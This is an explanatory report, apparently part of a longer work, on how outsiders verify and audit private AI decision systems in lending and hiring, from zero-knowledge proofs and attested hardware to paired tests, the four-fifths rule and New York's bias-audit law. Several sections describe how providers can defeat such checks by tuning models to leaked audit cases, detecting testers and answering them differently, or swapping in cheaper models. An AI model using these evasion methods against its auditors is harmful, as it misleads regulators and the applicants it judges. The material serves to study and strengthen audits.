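In September 2026, two months before *Sable*, Ansari's *Beyond Training* examined the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none of them offers proofs of this kind. Ansari rates the method as needing further research, which implies a wait of roughly five to ten years, because its overhead is orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. His estimate still seems reasonable for the largest models but too pessimistic for a mid-sized model that makes a few thousand slow decisions a day.

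Buyers should also ask how the proof system was set up, because some systems depend on a secret number that their creators generate and then destroy. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. To reduce this risk, a large group can generate the number together, which is safe if at least one member is honest. A powerful quantum computer would also break several of the systems with the smallest proofs. Systems that rely only on hash functions should resist such an attack, but their proofs are larger. This might matter if somebody disputes a mortgage decision twenty years later.

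### Secure hardware

Hardware attestation takes much less computation. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed so that even the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter it. When the host loads its model there, the processor calculates a hash of the program and the model and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The vendor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. The program inside the protected area also has to sign each reply, to link the applicant's rating to the program and model that were checked.

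Scaramuzza and colleagues cite earlier studies in which image models took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as normal to run inside such an area. A rating that takes a few seconds might then take five or ten, compared with minutes for a proof.

This method requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer. A flaw in the chip or its internal software could let an attacker forge attestations or read the secret data. So could a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Allen and colleagues call such attacks a recurring problem and caution that the method also requires some trust in whoever operates the machine. That is a problem here because the operator may be the suspect and has the machine in its building.

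Nvidia already sells graphics processors with this protection, but Ansari found that none of the four large providers offers customers an attestation with a model's replies through its ordinary interface. He attributes this to the providers' product decisions and thinks they could offer attestations within two or three years if a regulator required them.

### Proving a random sample

A provider can also prove only some of its decisions. It records all of them in a hash chain, and an auditor then picks a few at random for full proofs. When Scaramuzza and colleagues proved about one in ten decisions of their 110-parameter formula, the average time per decision fell from 594 milliseconds to 59, and at one in a hundred it was about 6.

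Sampling works well against widespread cheating. If the vendor used an unapproved formula for 300 applicants and the auditor sampled 1% of all decisions, the chance of catching at least one is 95%, since the chance of missing all 300 is about 0.99^300, or 5%. If the vendor cheated only one applicant, the chance of catching it is 1%. The vendor must record every decision before it learns which ones the auditor will check, so the random selection, like the seed of a lottery, must be impossible for the vendor to predict.

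| | Proof for every decision | Attested hardware | Proofs for a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | More than 100,000 times the running time for a very small model | About 1 to 2 times the running time, for image models | About a hundredth of the cost of proving everything |
| What one has to trust | The cryptography and, in some systems, the people who set it up | The manufacturer, the chip and, to some extent, the operator | The cryptography and the random choice of decisions |
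| Main weakness | Too slow for the largest models | Side-channel attacks and flaws in the chip | Probably misses a single unfair decision |

If the vendor has committed to its formula, data and scores, it can answer a single complaint by producing a proof when the applicant asks for one, without proving everything in advance. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider this the best use of full proofs, because the work of producing one is easier to justify for a disputed decision than for each of a million routine ones. The vendor would have to keep the old formula and the random numbers for as long as a complaint is possible.

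Allen and colleagues describe two further ways to save money. In the first, somebody who doubts a result runs the model again, and the two sides compare their intermediate results, starting in the middle and halving the disputed stretch each time. In a calculation of a million steps, about 20 comparisons are enough to find the single step on which they disagree, and a judge only has to check that step. But both sides need the model and the data, so neither remains secret. Their arithmetic must also be identical, and different graphics processors round numbers differently.

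The second method is a statistical check. The provider commits to all the intermediate values inside the model, and the verifier follows a random path through them. The check takes only milliseconds and can reveal that the provider used a smaller, cheaper model than it advertised. It does not yet fully protect against a provider that invents the intermediate values.

### A valid proof of an unlawful decision

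The main objection to all these methods is that they prove only that the vendor followed its formula, while the applicant wants to know whether the refusal was lawful. If the formula penalises women, valid proofs will confirm that it penalised each of them in the same way. Kroll and colleagues accept that a program can match its specification perfectly even when the specification is unlawful or bad policy.

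They answer that procedural regularity makes the other questions easier to settle. Once the vendor has proved that formula A produced all its scores, it can no longer blame a discriminatory pattern on a glitch or an old version. A court that orders the vendor to disclose A will see the formula that decided the cases. The vendor can also prove some facts about the formula, for example that an applicant's score would be the same if her gender were different. Such proofs can show whether a private model is accurate or fair, but someone still has to decide which facts the law requires, because the mathematics cannot determine that.

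False inputs are a harder problem. In the version of the loan example where the vendor used an outdated credit file, the vendor could have committed to the file of 16 February and correctly proved that the formula gave 583. To find the error, the applicant would have to open the commitment to the data and notice that it still included her old debt. A signature from the bureau would not reveal the error either, since it shows only who supplied a figure.

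A provider might also prove claims about one model but use another. In Scaramuzza and colleagues' credit example, the proofs cover test cases approved by a regulator. A lender could keep the approved model for the tests and score real customers with a different one, much as Volkswagen's engine software behaved differently during emissions tests. The researchers recommend combining proofs with hardware attestation of the system in daily use.

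Proofs about real decisions reduce this danger. If the committed model, run on the applicant's own data, gives the rating in her decision record, it hardly matters which model the host was running at the time. This works only if the vendor and the host made their commitments before she complained. Kroll and colleagues stress that designers have to build these methods in from the start, because nobody can add them to a decision after it is made.

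## Certifying that a private model is accurate or fair

Cryptographic model certification can check properties of a secret model, such as whether a vendor's formula predicts repayment well or refuses women more often than men. A proof that the vendor followed its formula does not show whether the formula is accurate or fair.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An auditor gives the vendor a set of test cases. The vendor commits to its model and proves in zero knowledge that the model meets a threshold on those cases, such as an error rate of at most 10%. If the proof is valid, the auditor certifies the commitment. For each score it sells, the vendor must then prove that the certified model produced that score, so that the vendor cannot switch models after the audit.

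Letting the provider run the test cases and report the answers would be simpler, but the provider could easily falsify them. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that a provider could hide one percentage point of excess unfairness by changing two answers out of 400, if the cases are split equally between two groups.

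### Accuracy and demographic parity

Suppose the auditor has n test cases, each with an input x and a correct answer y, and the model's answer is h(x). The error rate is

error = (number of cases where h(x) ≠ y) / n

and accuracy is 1 minus the error rate. A model that gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong has an error rate of 8% and an accuracy of 92%.

Demographic parity, one of the simplest measures of group fairness, compares how often two groups get the favourable answer. If h(x) is 1 for "grant" and 0 for "refuse", the gap is

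gap = | (1/n₀) Σ h(x) over group 0 − (1/n₁) Σ h(x) over group 1 |

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups. If the model would grant loans to 290 of 500 women and 350 of 500 men, the rates are 58% and 70% and the gap is 12 points. An auditor who allows 5 points would fail it. The auditor can calculate this gap without knowing any correct answers, which is convenient in lending because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

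### Three published schemes

*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to certify a private model's accuracy. The provider commits to its model, the client commits to the test cases, and both deposit money with a third party. The client then reveals the cases, and the provider must prove the promised accuracy or lose its deposit. For an image classifier, an ordinary computer could check the proof of one result in 10 seconds.

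*OATH* (2024) certifies a model's group fairness, including after the model goes into use. The provider's customers give the auditor commitments to their queries and the answers they received, and the auditor can later demand proofs about a sample of these. The scheme assumes that the provider, the customers and the auditor do not collude.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on a model's demographic parity gap without using test cases. The calculation uses the model's parameters and some statistics about the population, such as the difference between men's and women's average income. The provider then proves that it did the calculation correctly. For a model with 47 million parameters, the proof took 343 seconds, which the researchers estimate is about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. However, the limit may be well above the true gap, so a fair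 model could fail to get a useful certificate. The limit also applies only to populations that fit the statistics, and national census figures may not describe the people who apply to a particular lender.

### How a bad model can pass

A vendor that sees the test cases before it commits to its model can prepare for them. Luck and colleagues tested the extent of this problem on six public data sets that fairness researchers often use, covering subjects such as employment, credit card defaults and reoffending. From each set they reserved 30% as fresh cases and used 1,000 others for the audit, or 500 for the smallest set. Playing the part of a dishonest provider, they altered the training data with the audit cases in mind and trained decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. They varied how much they altered the data, from none to the maximum, and averaged the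 results over ten runs. The fairness experiments covered three of the data sets and compared men with women.

| Provider's aim | Type of model | Result on the audit cases | Result on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give wrong answers | Decision tree | Over 99% accuracy | Under 30% accuracy |
| Treat the sexes differently | Decision tree | Parity gap close to 0 | Parity gap close to 1 |
| Deny nearly everyone | Decision tree | Accuracy close to 100%, with an ordinary denial rate | Almost everyone denied, about 60% accuracy |
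| Give wrong answers | Neural network | 88.8% accuracy | 69.8% accuracy |

The first row has the most dramatic accuracy figures in the study, but no lender would want that model. The researchers designed it to be wrong, and its 30% accuracy is worse than tossing a coin when there are only two possible answers. The experiment on denials is closer to what a company might be tempted to do, because an insurer saves money by rejecting claims. With the model from that experiment, it could reject nearly all of them while holding a certificate of near-perfect accuracy. A parity gap close to 1 means that almost everyone of one sex got the favourable answer and almost nobody of the other did.

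The attacks also worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit data. The researchers prove that a decision tree can answer every audit case correctly and still refuse almost everyone else. The method also worked on XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many trees. The evidence for neural networks is weaker, and the researchers call it preliminary. An audit that required 95% accuracy would have rejected the network in the table.

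An auditor might try to detect the alterations by having the provider prove that its training data resemble the audit data. Luck and colleagues tried two standard statistical tests, one for differences in averages and one for differences in spread, and neither detected any of the altered data sets. The altered data matched the audit data more closely than honest data did. An auditor might find such a close match suspicious, but a provider could make it less close by accepting a somewhat higher risk of failing the audit.

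### Why valid proofs do not prevent this

The provider in these experiments truthfully proves that its committed model answers more than 99% of the audit cases correctly. Soundness and binding do not help here, because the proof covers only the audit cases, while the auditor wants to know how the model will treat future customers. The result is like marks from an exam whose questions have leaked, which are correct but give little evidence of what the candidates know.

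Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six certify accuracy and are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public data set, an option the schemes' designers had suggested. The other three depend on data that the provider chooses. In one of these, P2NIA, the provider supplies both the test cases and the model's answers, and nothing proves that the answers came from the model.

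The three schemes that resisted the attack were one by Kang and colleagues, OATH, and FairProof, which certifies fairness for one customer at a time. OATH resisted it only because it later checks customers' queries, since its initial certificate is vulnerable if the provider chooses the data.

The researchers chose the nine schemes as examples, so six out of nine is not an estimate for the whole field. They stress that the cryptography in these schemes is sound, and they report no case of a company cheating in this way. Their criticism is more credible because one of the researchers, Nicolas Papernot, helped design two of the schemes they found vulnerable.

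### Proofs about training

Since the deception lies in the training data, a regulator might ask the provider to prove how it trained the model. In a proof of training, the provider commits to its data and its finished model, then proves that a prescribed procedure produced the model from the data. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, a system that also lets an auditor request other calculations on the committed data or model once the provider has given this proof. Each answer comes with a proof that it is correct.

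Such proofs are slow because training consists of many small adjustments to the model. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, estimate that proving every step for VGG-11, an image classifier, would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task, is more manageable. For language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the time to prove one step at two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours, which a vendor that fine-tunes its model twice a year could manage.

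But a proof of training would not have stopped the provider in Luck and colleagues' experiments, because the provider followed the training procedure correctly and was dishonest only in the data it used.

The study's result on privacy shows the same weakness. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person by adding random noise during training. The provider has a reason to cheat because noise makes the model less useful. A scheme called Confidential-DPproof lets the provider prove that it added the required amount. According to *zkLLMPoT*, such a proof can take around 100 hours even for a small set of images. But the required amount depends on an assumption about how much each person contributes to the data. If the provider gives some people more weight than the method assumes, they get much less protection than the certificate states, even though the proof is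 valid. Luck and colleagues argue for this but do not measure it in their evaluation.

Other methods need less computation than a full proof but also take the data on trust. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the provider seals a record of its training and an auditor repeats selected steps. The method does not try to detect harmful data that the provider declared openly. Tan and colleagues replace the proof of training with a proof of how stable the finished model's performance on the training data remains under a series of small changes to its parameters. The proof took 89 minutes for VGG-11. In their experiments, this measure of stability exposed flawed models that had passed ordinary accuracy tests, but they assume that someone has authenticated the training data.

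Each person could authenticate their data by signing their own record with a private key. The provider could then prove that every record came from a different person, which would prevent it from giving anyone extra weight. Luck and colleagues suggest this but have not built it, and few loan applicants have a signing key.

### Fixing the model before drawing the test cases

For accuracy and fairness, Luck and colleagues propose a simpler remedy. The vendor first commits to its model. The auditor then draws test cases at random from the population the certificate is meant to cover, and the vendor proves its result on those cases. Because the vendor can no longer adapt the model to the test, the result is evidence about the whole population, as in a random opinion poll. Kang and colleagues already used this order in 2022, and *zkLLMPoT* uses it for language models.

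The cases must also be new to the vendor. Even if the auditor waits for the commitment before picking cases from a public collection, the vendor may have prepared for the entire collection.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of cases an auditor needs. If the auditor draws n cases independently, then

P(|observed error − true error| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

where δ is the margin. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This gives 2e^(−0.005n) ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40) / 0.005, or 737.8. The auditor therefore needs 738 cases, whether the lender has ten thousand applicants or ten million.

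Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases the auditor needs. Checking demographic parity also takes more cases than checking accuracy, because the auditor has to estimate a rate for each group and the errors in the two estimates can add up.

| What the auditor estimates, at 95% confidence | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate within 5 points | 738 |
| Error rate within 2 points | 4,612 |
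| Error rate within 1 point | 18,445 |
| Parity gap within 5 points | 3,506 in each group |

These margins affect what a certificate guarantees. Suppose the regulator allows an error rate of 10%. With 738 cases, a compliant model could show 15% by chance, so Luck and colleagues' method would accept anything up to 15%. But a model with a true error rate of 20% could also show 15%, so the certificate guarantees only that the true rate is probably no higher than 20%. The auditor could get a stricter guarantee by accepting only models that show 5% or less, but would then reject many compliant ones.

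The calculation also assumes a single attempt. If each bad model has a 5% chance of passing, a vendor that submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one certified. The auditor can limit the number of attempts or require a higher confidence level for each. With 1,337 cases per audit instead of 738, the chance that any of 20 bad models passes stays below 5%.

### What repeated audits cost

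Proofs for small models take little computing time. Scaramuzza and colleagues measured 0.74 seconds per proof for a small credit-risk model, so 738 proofs would take about nine minutes. *zkLLMPoT* reports 131 seconds for a language model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. At that rate, 738 cases would take one graphics processor almost 27 hours. The true figure would be higher because the measurement leaves out some of the model's operations.

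The test cases are likely to cost more than the computing. The vendor sees them during the audit, so the auditor can't safely reuse them. If the vendor updates its model every month, the auditor needs 8,856 new cases a year to check accuracy to within 5 points, and more than 84,000 to check the parity gap to the same precision.

Cases with known correct answers are especially hard to find in lending. The auditor must wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and never learns it for people who were refused. Past borrowers are therefore not a random sample of applicants, and a guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality does not cover the applicants missing from the sample.

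Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives to collecting fresh cases for every audit. Secure multi-party computation could hide the cases from the vendor so that the auditor could reuse them, but it requires more computation. The auditor could instead check real customers' queries continuously, as *OATH* does, but this needs the customers' cooperation and finds an unfair model only after it has begun to affect people. The researchers leave a detailed comparison to later work.

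### Changes after certification

The guarantee covers the population the auditor sampled. If the auditor used last year's applicants and the lender then starts advertising to students, the error rate may rise even though the model has not changed. A recession could have the same effect. Continuous checks would eventually reveal a change in how often each group gets a loan, but a rise in wrong predictions would appear only as borrowers failed to repay.

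Models change too, and each new version needs a new commitment and a new audit. In the loan case, the certificate would have to cover both the vendor's formula and the host's language model. A certificate issued in February would have stopped applying on 2 March, when the host replaced its model. A regulator could exempt minor changes from a new audit, but these are hard to identify because one sentence in a prompt may alter the ratings.

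The lender can also make a fairness certificate worthless by changing the score threshold, without changing the model. The parity gap depends on who scores above the threshold. If the auditor certified the system for a threshold of 600 and the lender raises it to 650, the gap may be quite different. The certificate should therefore state the threshold, and the lender should have to prove that it still uses the same one.

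### Legal standards and single thresholds

Even an up-to-date certificate may use the wrong measure of fairness. Demographic parity is only one definition. Another, equal opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. Suppose 800 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women would repay, and a lender with perfect foresight lends to exactly those people. Its equal-opportunity gap is zero, but its parity gap is 20 points. If it instead lends to 700 people in each group, choosing the safest first, the parity gap falls to zero. But it then refuses 100 of the 800 men who would have repaid and none of the 600 women who would have, so the equal-opportunity gap is 12.5 points.

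The auditor can certify either measure, but a single measure with a permitted gap may not capture what the law requires, because compliance with discrimination law often depends on whether a company had a good reason for a difference between groups. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore treat proofs as evidence that an auditor can use in deciding whether a company complied.

A certificate about a group also provides little information about any one member. If the vendor's model has a certified accuracy of 92%, the woman who was refused a loan could still be among the 8% it gets wrong. FairProof would give her a certificate about how the model treats people similar to her. But Zhang and colleagues report that FairProof has handled only a very small network, with 130 parameters, and needed several minutes for each proof.

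## Testing a system without the provider's help

A black-box audit tests a system using only its inputs and outputs. An outsider can run one even if the provider refuses to help, whereas certification requires the provider to commit to a model and prove things about it. The auditor can send the system invented cases or collect the results that real people received.

### Paired applications and repeated queries

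In a paired test, the auditor sends applications that differ in one trait, such as the applicant's sex, and compares the answers. The method is older than hiring software. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) credits the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan with first documenting discrimination this way on a small scale. They sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more replies than similar ones with typically Black names. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study of 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, which found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions.

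Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs of résumés to an employer's screening tool. The résumés in each pair are identical except that one has a man's first name and the other has a woman's. In 940 pairs, both résumés get the same result. In 45 pairs only the man advances, and in 15 only the woman does. If the name made no difference, the 60 split pairs should divide about evenly. The test statistic is (45 − 15) / √60 = 3.9, well above 1.96, the usual cut-off for a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

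Because nothing else differs within a pair, the auditor can be fairly sure that the name caused the gap. The auditor will find it harder to know what the tool inferred from the name, since names also suggest age and social class. If the tool uses a language model whose output varies randomly, the auditor also has to send each résumé several times to separate the effect of the name from that variation.

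When a provider offers a public interface, an auditor can query it without applying for access. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru ran 1,270 photographs through three commercial services that guess a person's sex from their face. The highest error rate among the services was about 35% for darker-skinned women and no more than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Such audits can change how vendors behave, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System*, but researchers usually build them by hand and run them only once.

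### The four-fifths rule

Testing with invented applicants shows only how the system treats those applicants. To learn how it treats real applicants, an auditor needs their results, which may come from volunteers, public records or the employer.

American auditors usually compare such results using the four-fifths rule, an employment guideline. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

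Suppose a screening tool advances 240 of 400 men and 90 of 200 women. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails. To check that the gap is not just luck, Bommasani and colleagues also calculate

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. Here p is 330/600, or 0.55. The square root is 0.0431, and z is 0.15 / 0.0431 = 3.48. If sex had no connection with the results, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 2,000 samples.

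The auditor needs both calculations. If the tool had advanced 24 of 40 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be only 1.10, and chance would produce such a gap about 27% of the time. A small employer can therefore fail the four-fifths rule by chance. A large employer with 20,000 applicants in each group and rates of 60% and 57% would pass the rule with a ratio of 0.95, but z would exceed 6, so the gap would almost certainly be real.

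A regulator could conclude from the original figures that the gap is probably not due to chance and is large enough to investigate, but not that the employer broke the law. American law allows a practice with unequal results if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and selection rates do not measure either. The figures also cannot show whether a particular woman would have advanced under a fairer tool.

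Even the gap itself may disappear once the regulator separates the jobs.

| Position | Men who advanced | Women who advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 210 of 300 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Manager | 30 of 100 (30%) | 55 of 150 (37%) |
| Both together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

Women do as well as men for one job and better for the other. Their overall rate is lower only because most of them applied for the job that is harder to get.

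Pooling results across jobs can also hide a gap. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the results of 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on how they play online games. Across all jobs, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which does not suggest adverse impact. But when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

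The 10.6% figure is corrected for the number of tests, because a few of the 772 positions would fail by chance. Without that correction, it would be 17.6%. The corrected figure may still be too low, because only about 40% of applicants stated their race and the researchers had to exclude positions where too few did.

Regulators may also use such findings less than before. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent. Bommasani and colleagues considered the order's effect on employment law still unclear in 2026.

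### What inputs and outputs leave out

An auditor can test only a limited number of inputs. If 3,000 randomly chosen queries reveal no violation, the auditor can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than about one case in 1,000, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. A lender with a million applicants could still have wrongly refused nearly 1,000 of them. The test might also miss a rule that applies only to one postcode.

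A difference in outcomes also does not show what caused it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a study by Lambrecht and Tucker, who found that an advertisement for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men, although the advertiser had not targeted either sex. They attributed this largely to price, because young women are more expensive to reach and a system that minimises costs shows them fewer cheap advertisements. An outsider who saw only who received the advertisement might have concluded that the model was prejudiced.

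Testers also rarely see a representative sample of the people a system affects. When volunteers send in their loan refusals, for example, people with a grievance are more likely to take part. A single tool is only one stage of a longer process, so *Applied and Filtered* traced candidates through several stages of recruitment at a public employment agency instead of testing one algorithm.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need to see inside the system. With a model's parameters, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the answer most, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing where they are. With the training data and the developer's own test results, the auditor can choose better tests. The paper makes a convincing methodological case that access helps, but it does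 not measure how many more violations auditors would find.

The pymetrics study illustrates the benefit of a provider's cooperation. At the researchers' request, the vendor ran 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, which produced almost 465,000 results that no outsider could have collected. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models, so the software did not shut anyone out completely. However, the models tended to reject the same people. Under a realistic assumption about where people apply, an applicant would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the models had decided independently, 10 would have been enough.

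The vendor agreed to this research and could not edit or veto it. Companies that expect bad results are less likely to agree. If they refuse, an auditor would need legal power to compel access.

### Recognising the tester

A provider can defeat a test by designing a system to comply only while it is being tested. The best-documented case is Volkswagen. American regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, where the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, and then switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

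Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They could do this without reading the software, but their results did not show why emissions rose. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted to the software only after regulators threatened not to approve its new models.

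A hiring tool could detect an audit more easily than a car can detect a laboratory test, because hundreds of nearly identical résumés from new email accounts and one network address would stand out. The vendor could then send those résumés to a fair model and everyone else's to the usual one. An auditor can make detection harder by spreading the résumés over many accounts and weeks, and by making them as varied as real applications.

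### Audits under manipulation

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who sees only one interface cannot detect manipulation if the manipulated answers meet the fairness threshold. An honest provider with a fair model could have given exactly the same answers, so the auditor can determine whether the interface complies but not whether the provider does.

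The paper's remedy is to compare the audit interface with a second source, even an imperfect one. Suppose the interface advances 57% of women, but in a group of 200 real female applicants, only 90, or 45%, report that they advanced. The gap is suspicious but not conclusive, since rejected women may have been more willing to respond. The auditor can then submit the same 200 applications to the interface. If it advances 114 of them, response bias cannot explain the difference, because the applicants are the same. The provider would have to show that the model had changed or that its outputs are random.

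A provider can also answer an audit honestly and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) analyses a provider that declares what type of model it uses, such as decision trees, and answers the auditor's queries. The provider may then switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers to those queries. If the type is simple, well-chosen queries leave the provider little room to change the model. If it is flexible enough to fit any data, as large models nearly are, no choice of queries works better than picking them at random. The paper leaves open whether a practical audit could resist this manipulation.

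Auditors can also use what they already know to detect false answers. If a tool rejects people whom experienced recruiters consider obviously qualified, or accepts people they consider hopeless, its answers may be false. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyzes when this protects the auditor and how large a deviation should raise suspicion. Auditors must keep this knowledge private, like the test cases in a certification.

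*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) mentions other ways providers can mislead an audit, such as giving fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions and presenting biased samples as evidence of fairness. All this research consists of proofs and laboratory experiments, so it shows that manipulation is possible but not how common it is.

### Has the service swapped its model?

A host could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one its customers pay for. That would breach its contract and could change borderline decisions such as the refused loan.

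*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, and found that model substitution was widespread among them. One service that claimed to offer GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. The paper recommends running the same benchmark in at least three separate sessions and treating large swings in accuracy or response time as a warning sign. Because the audited services were unofficial resellers, the finding is weak evidence about established hosts.

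Replacing only some of the answers is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried an earlier statistical test that compares a service's answers with a sample from the genuine model. When the service replaced 20% of its answers, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest service.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does considerably better. Substitute models are hard to detect because honest hosts also differ from one another, since they choose their own randomness settings and add their own prompts. These choices shift all of a host's answers in a similar way, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that the real one would be unlikely to write.

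The auditor therefore runs the claimed model on a separate computer and measures how surprising it finds each answer. For an answer made of tokens 1 to L, the score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it), Hₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average, and σₜ² is the variance. The program first finds the randomness setting at which the scores of the whole batch average about zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's own choices. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than an honest host would produce under any of 16 to 19 plausible configurations, it flags the service.

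The company tested the method on real answers from services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The table shows the chance of detection for requests like those ordinary users send.

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
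| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A test of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so a customer could easily run it every month. The last row shows a serious gap, though. Even when the service replaced a quarter of its answers with that version of the previous release, the test detected the change only 7% of the time. A host that wants to cheat would probably choose a substitute that is hard to tell from the original, and an old release is an obvious candidate.

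False alarms matter too, because an accusation can end a business relationship. The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on any of 26 honest services. At that rate, a customer who tests an honest service every month has a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. If the customer repeats the test after each alarm, the chance of two false alarms in a row is about 0.5% in any given month.

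The method works only if the auditor can get the claimed model's parameters. If the loan vendor's host runs a proprietary model, the vendor cannot use the method. An alarm suggests that some answers did not come from the claimed model but does not identify which ones, so it could not show that the applicant's rating came from a substitute.

### New York City's bias audit law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law, Local Law 144, on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool after publishing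 a very low one.

The law regulates employers, not the vendors that build the tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that it also leaves the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may therefore see only a spreadsheet of outcomes.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers soon after New York City's Local Law 144 took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example by outweighing every other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool does, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey replied that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call a missing report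 "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether it is a violation.

Publishing an audit can be riskier for an employer than withholding it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, but a low impact ratio on a website could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive case. Audit firms told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. This may be one reason only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8.

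Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The figures conflict less than they appear to, because an audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8. The later sample is also much larger.

Missing data make many of these ratios unreliable. Suppose the employer that advanced 90 of 200 women does not know the sex of another 50 applicants. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be between 36% (90/250), with all of them rejected, and 56% (140/250), with all of them advanced. The men's rate is 60%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.93, and the audit cannot establish whether the tool passes.

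83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if these applicants all belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. Under a milder assumption, the share was 28%.

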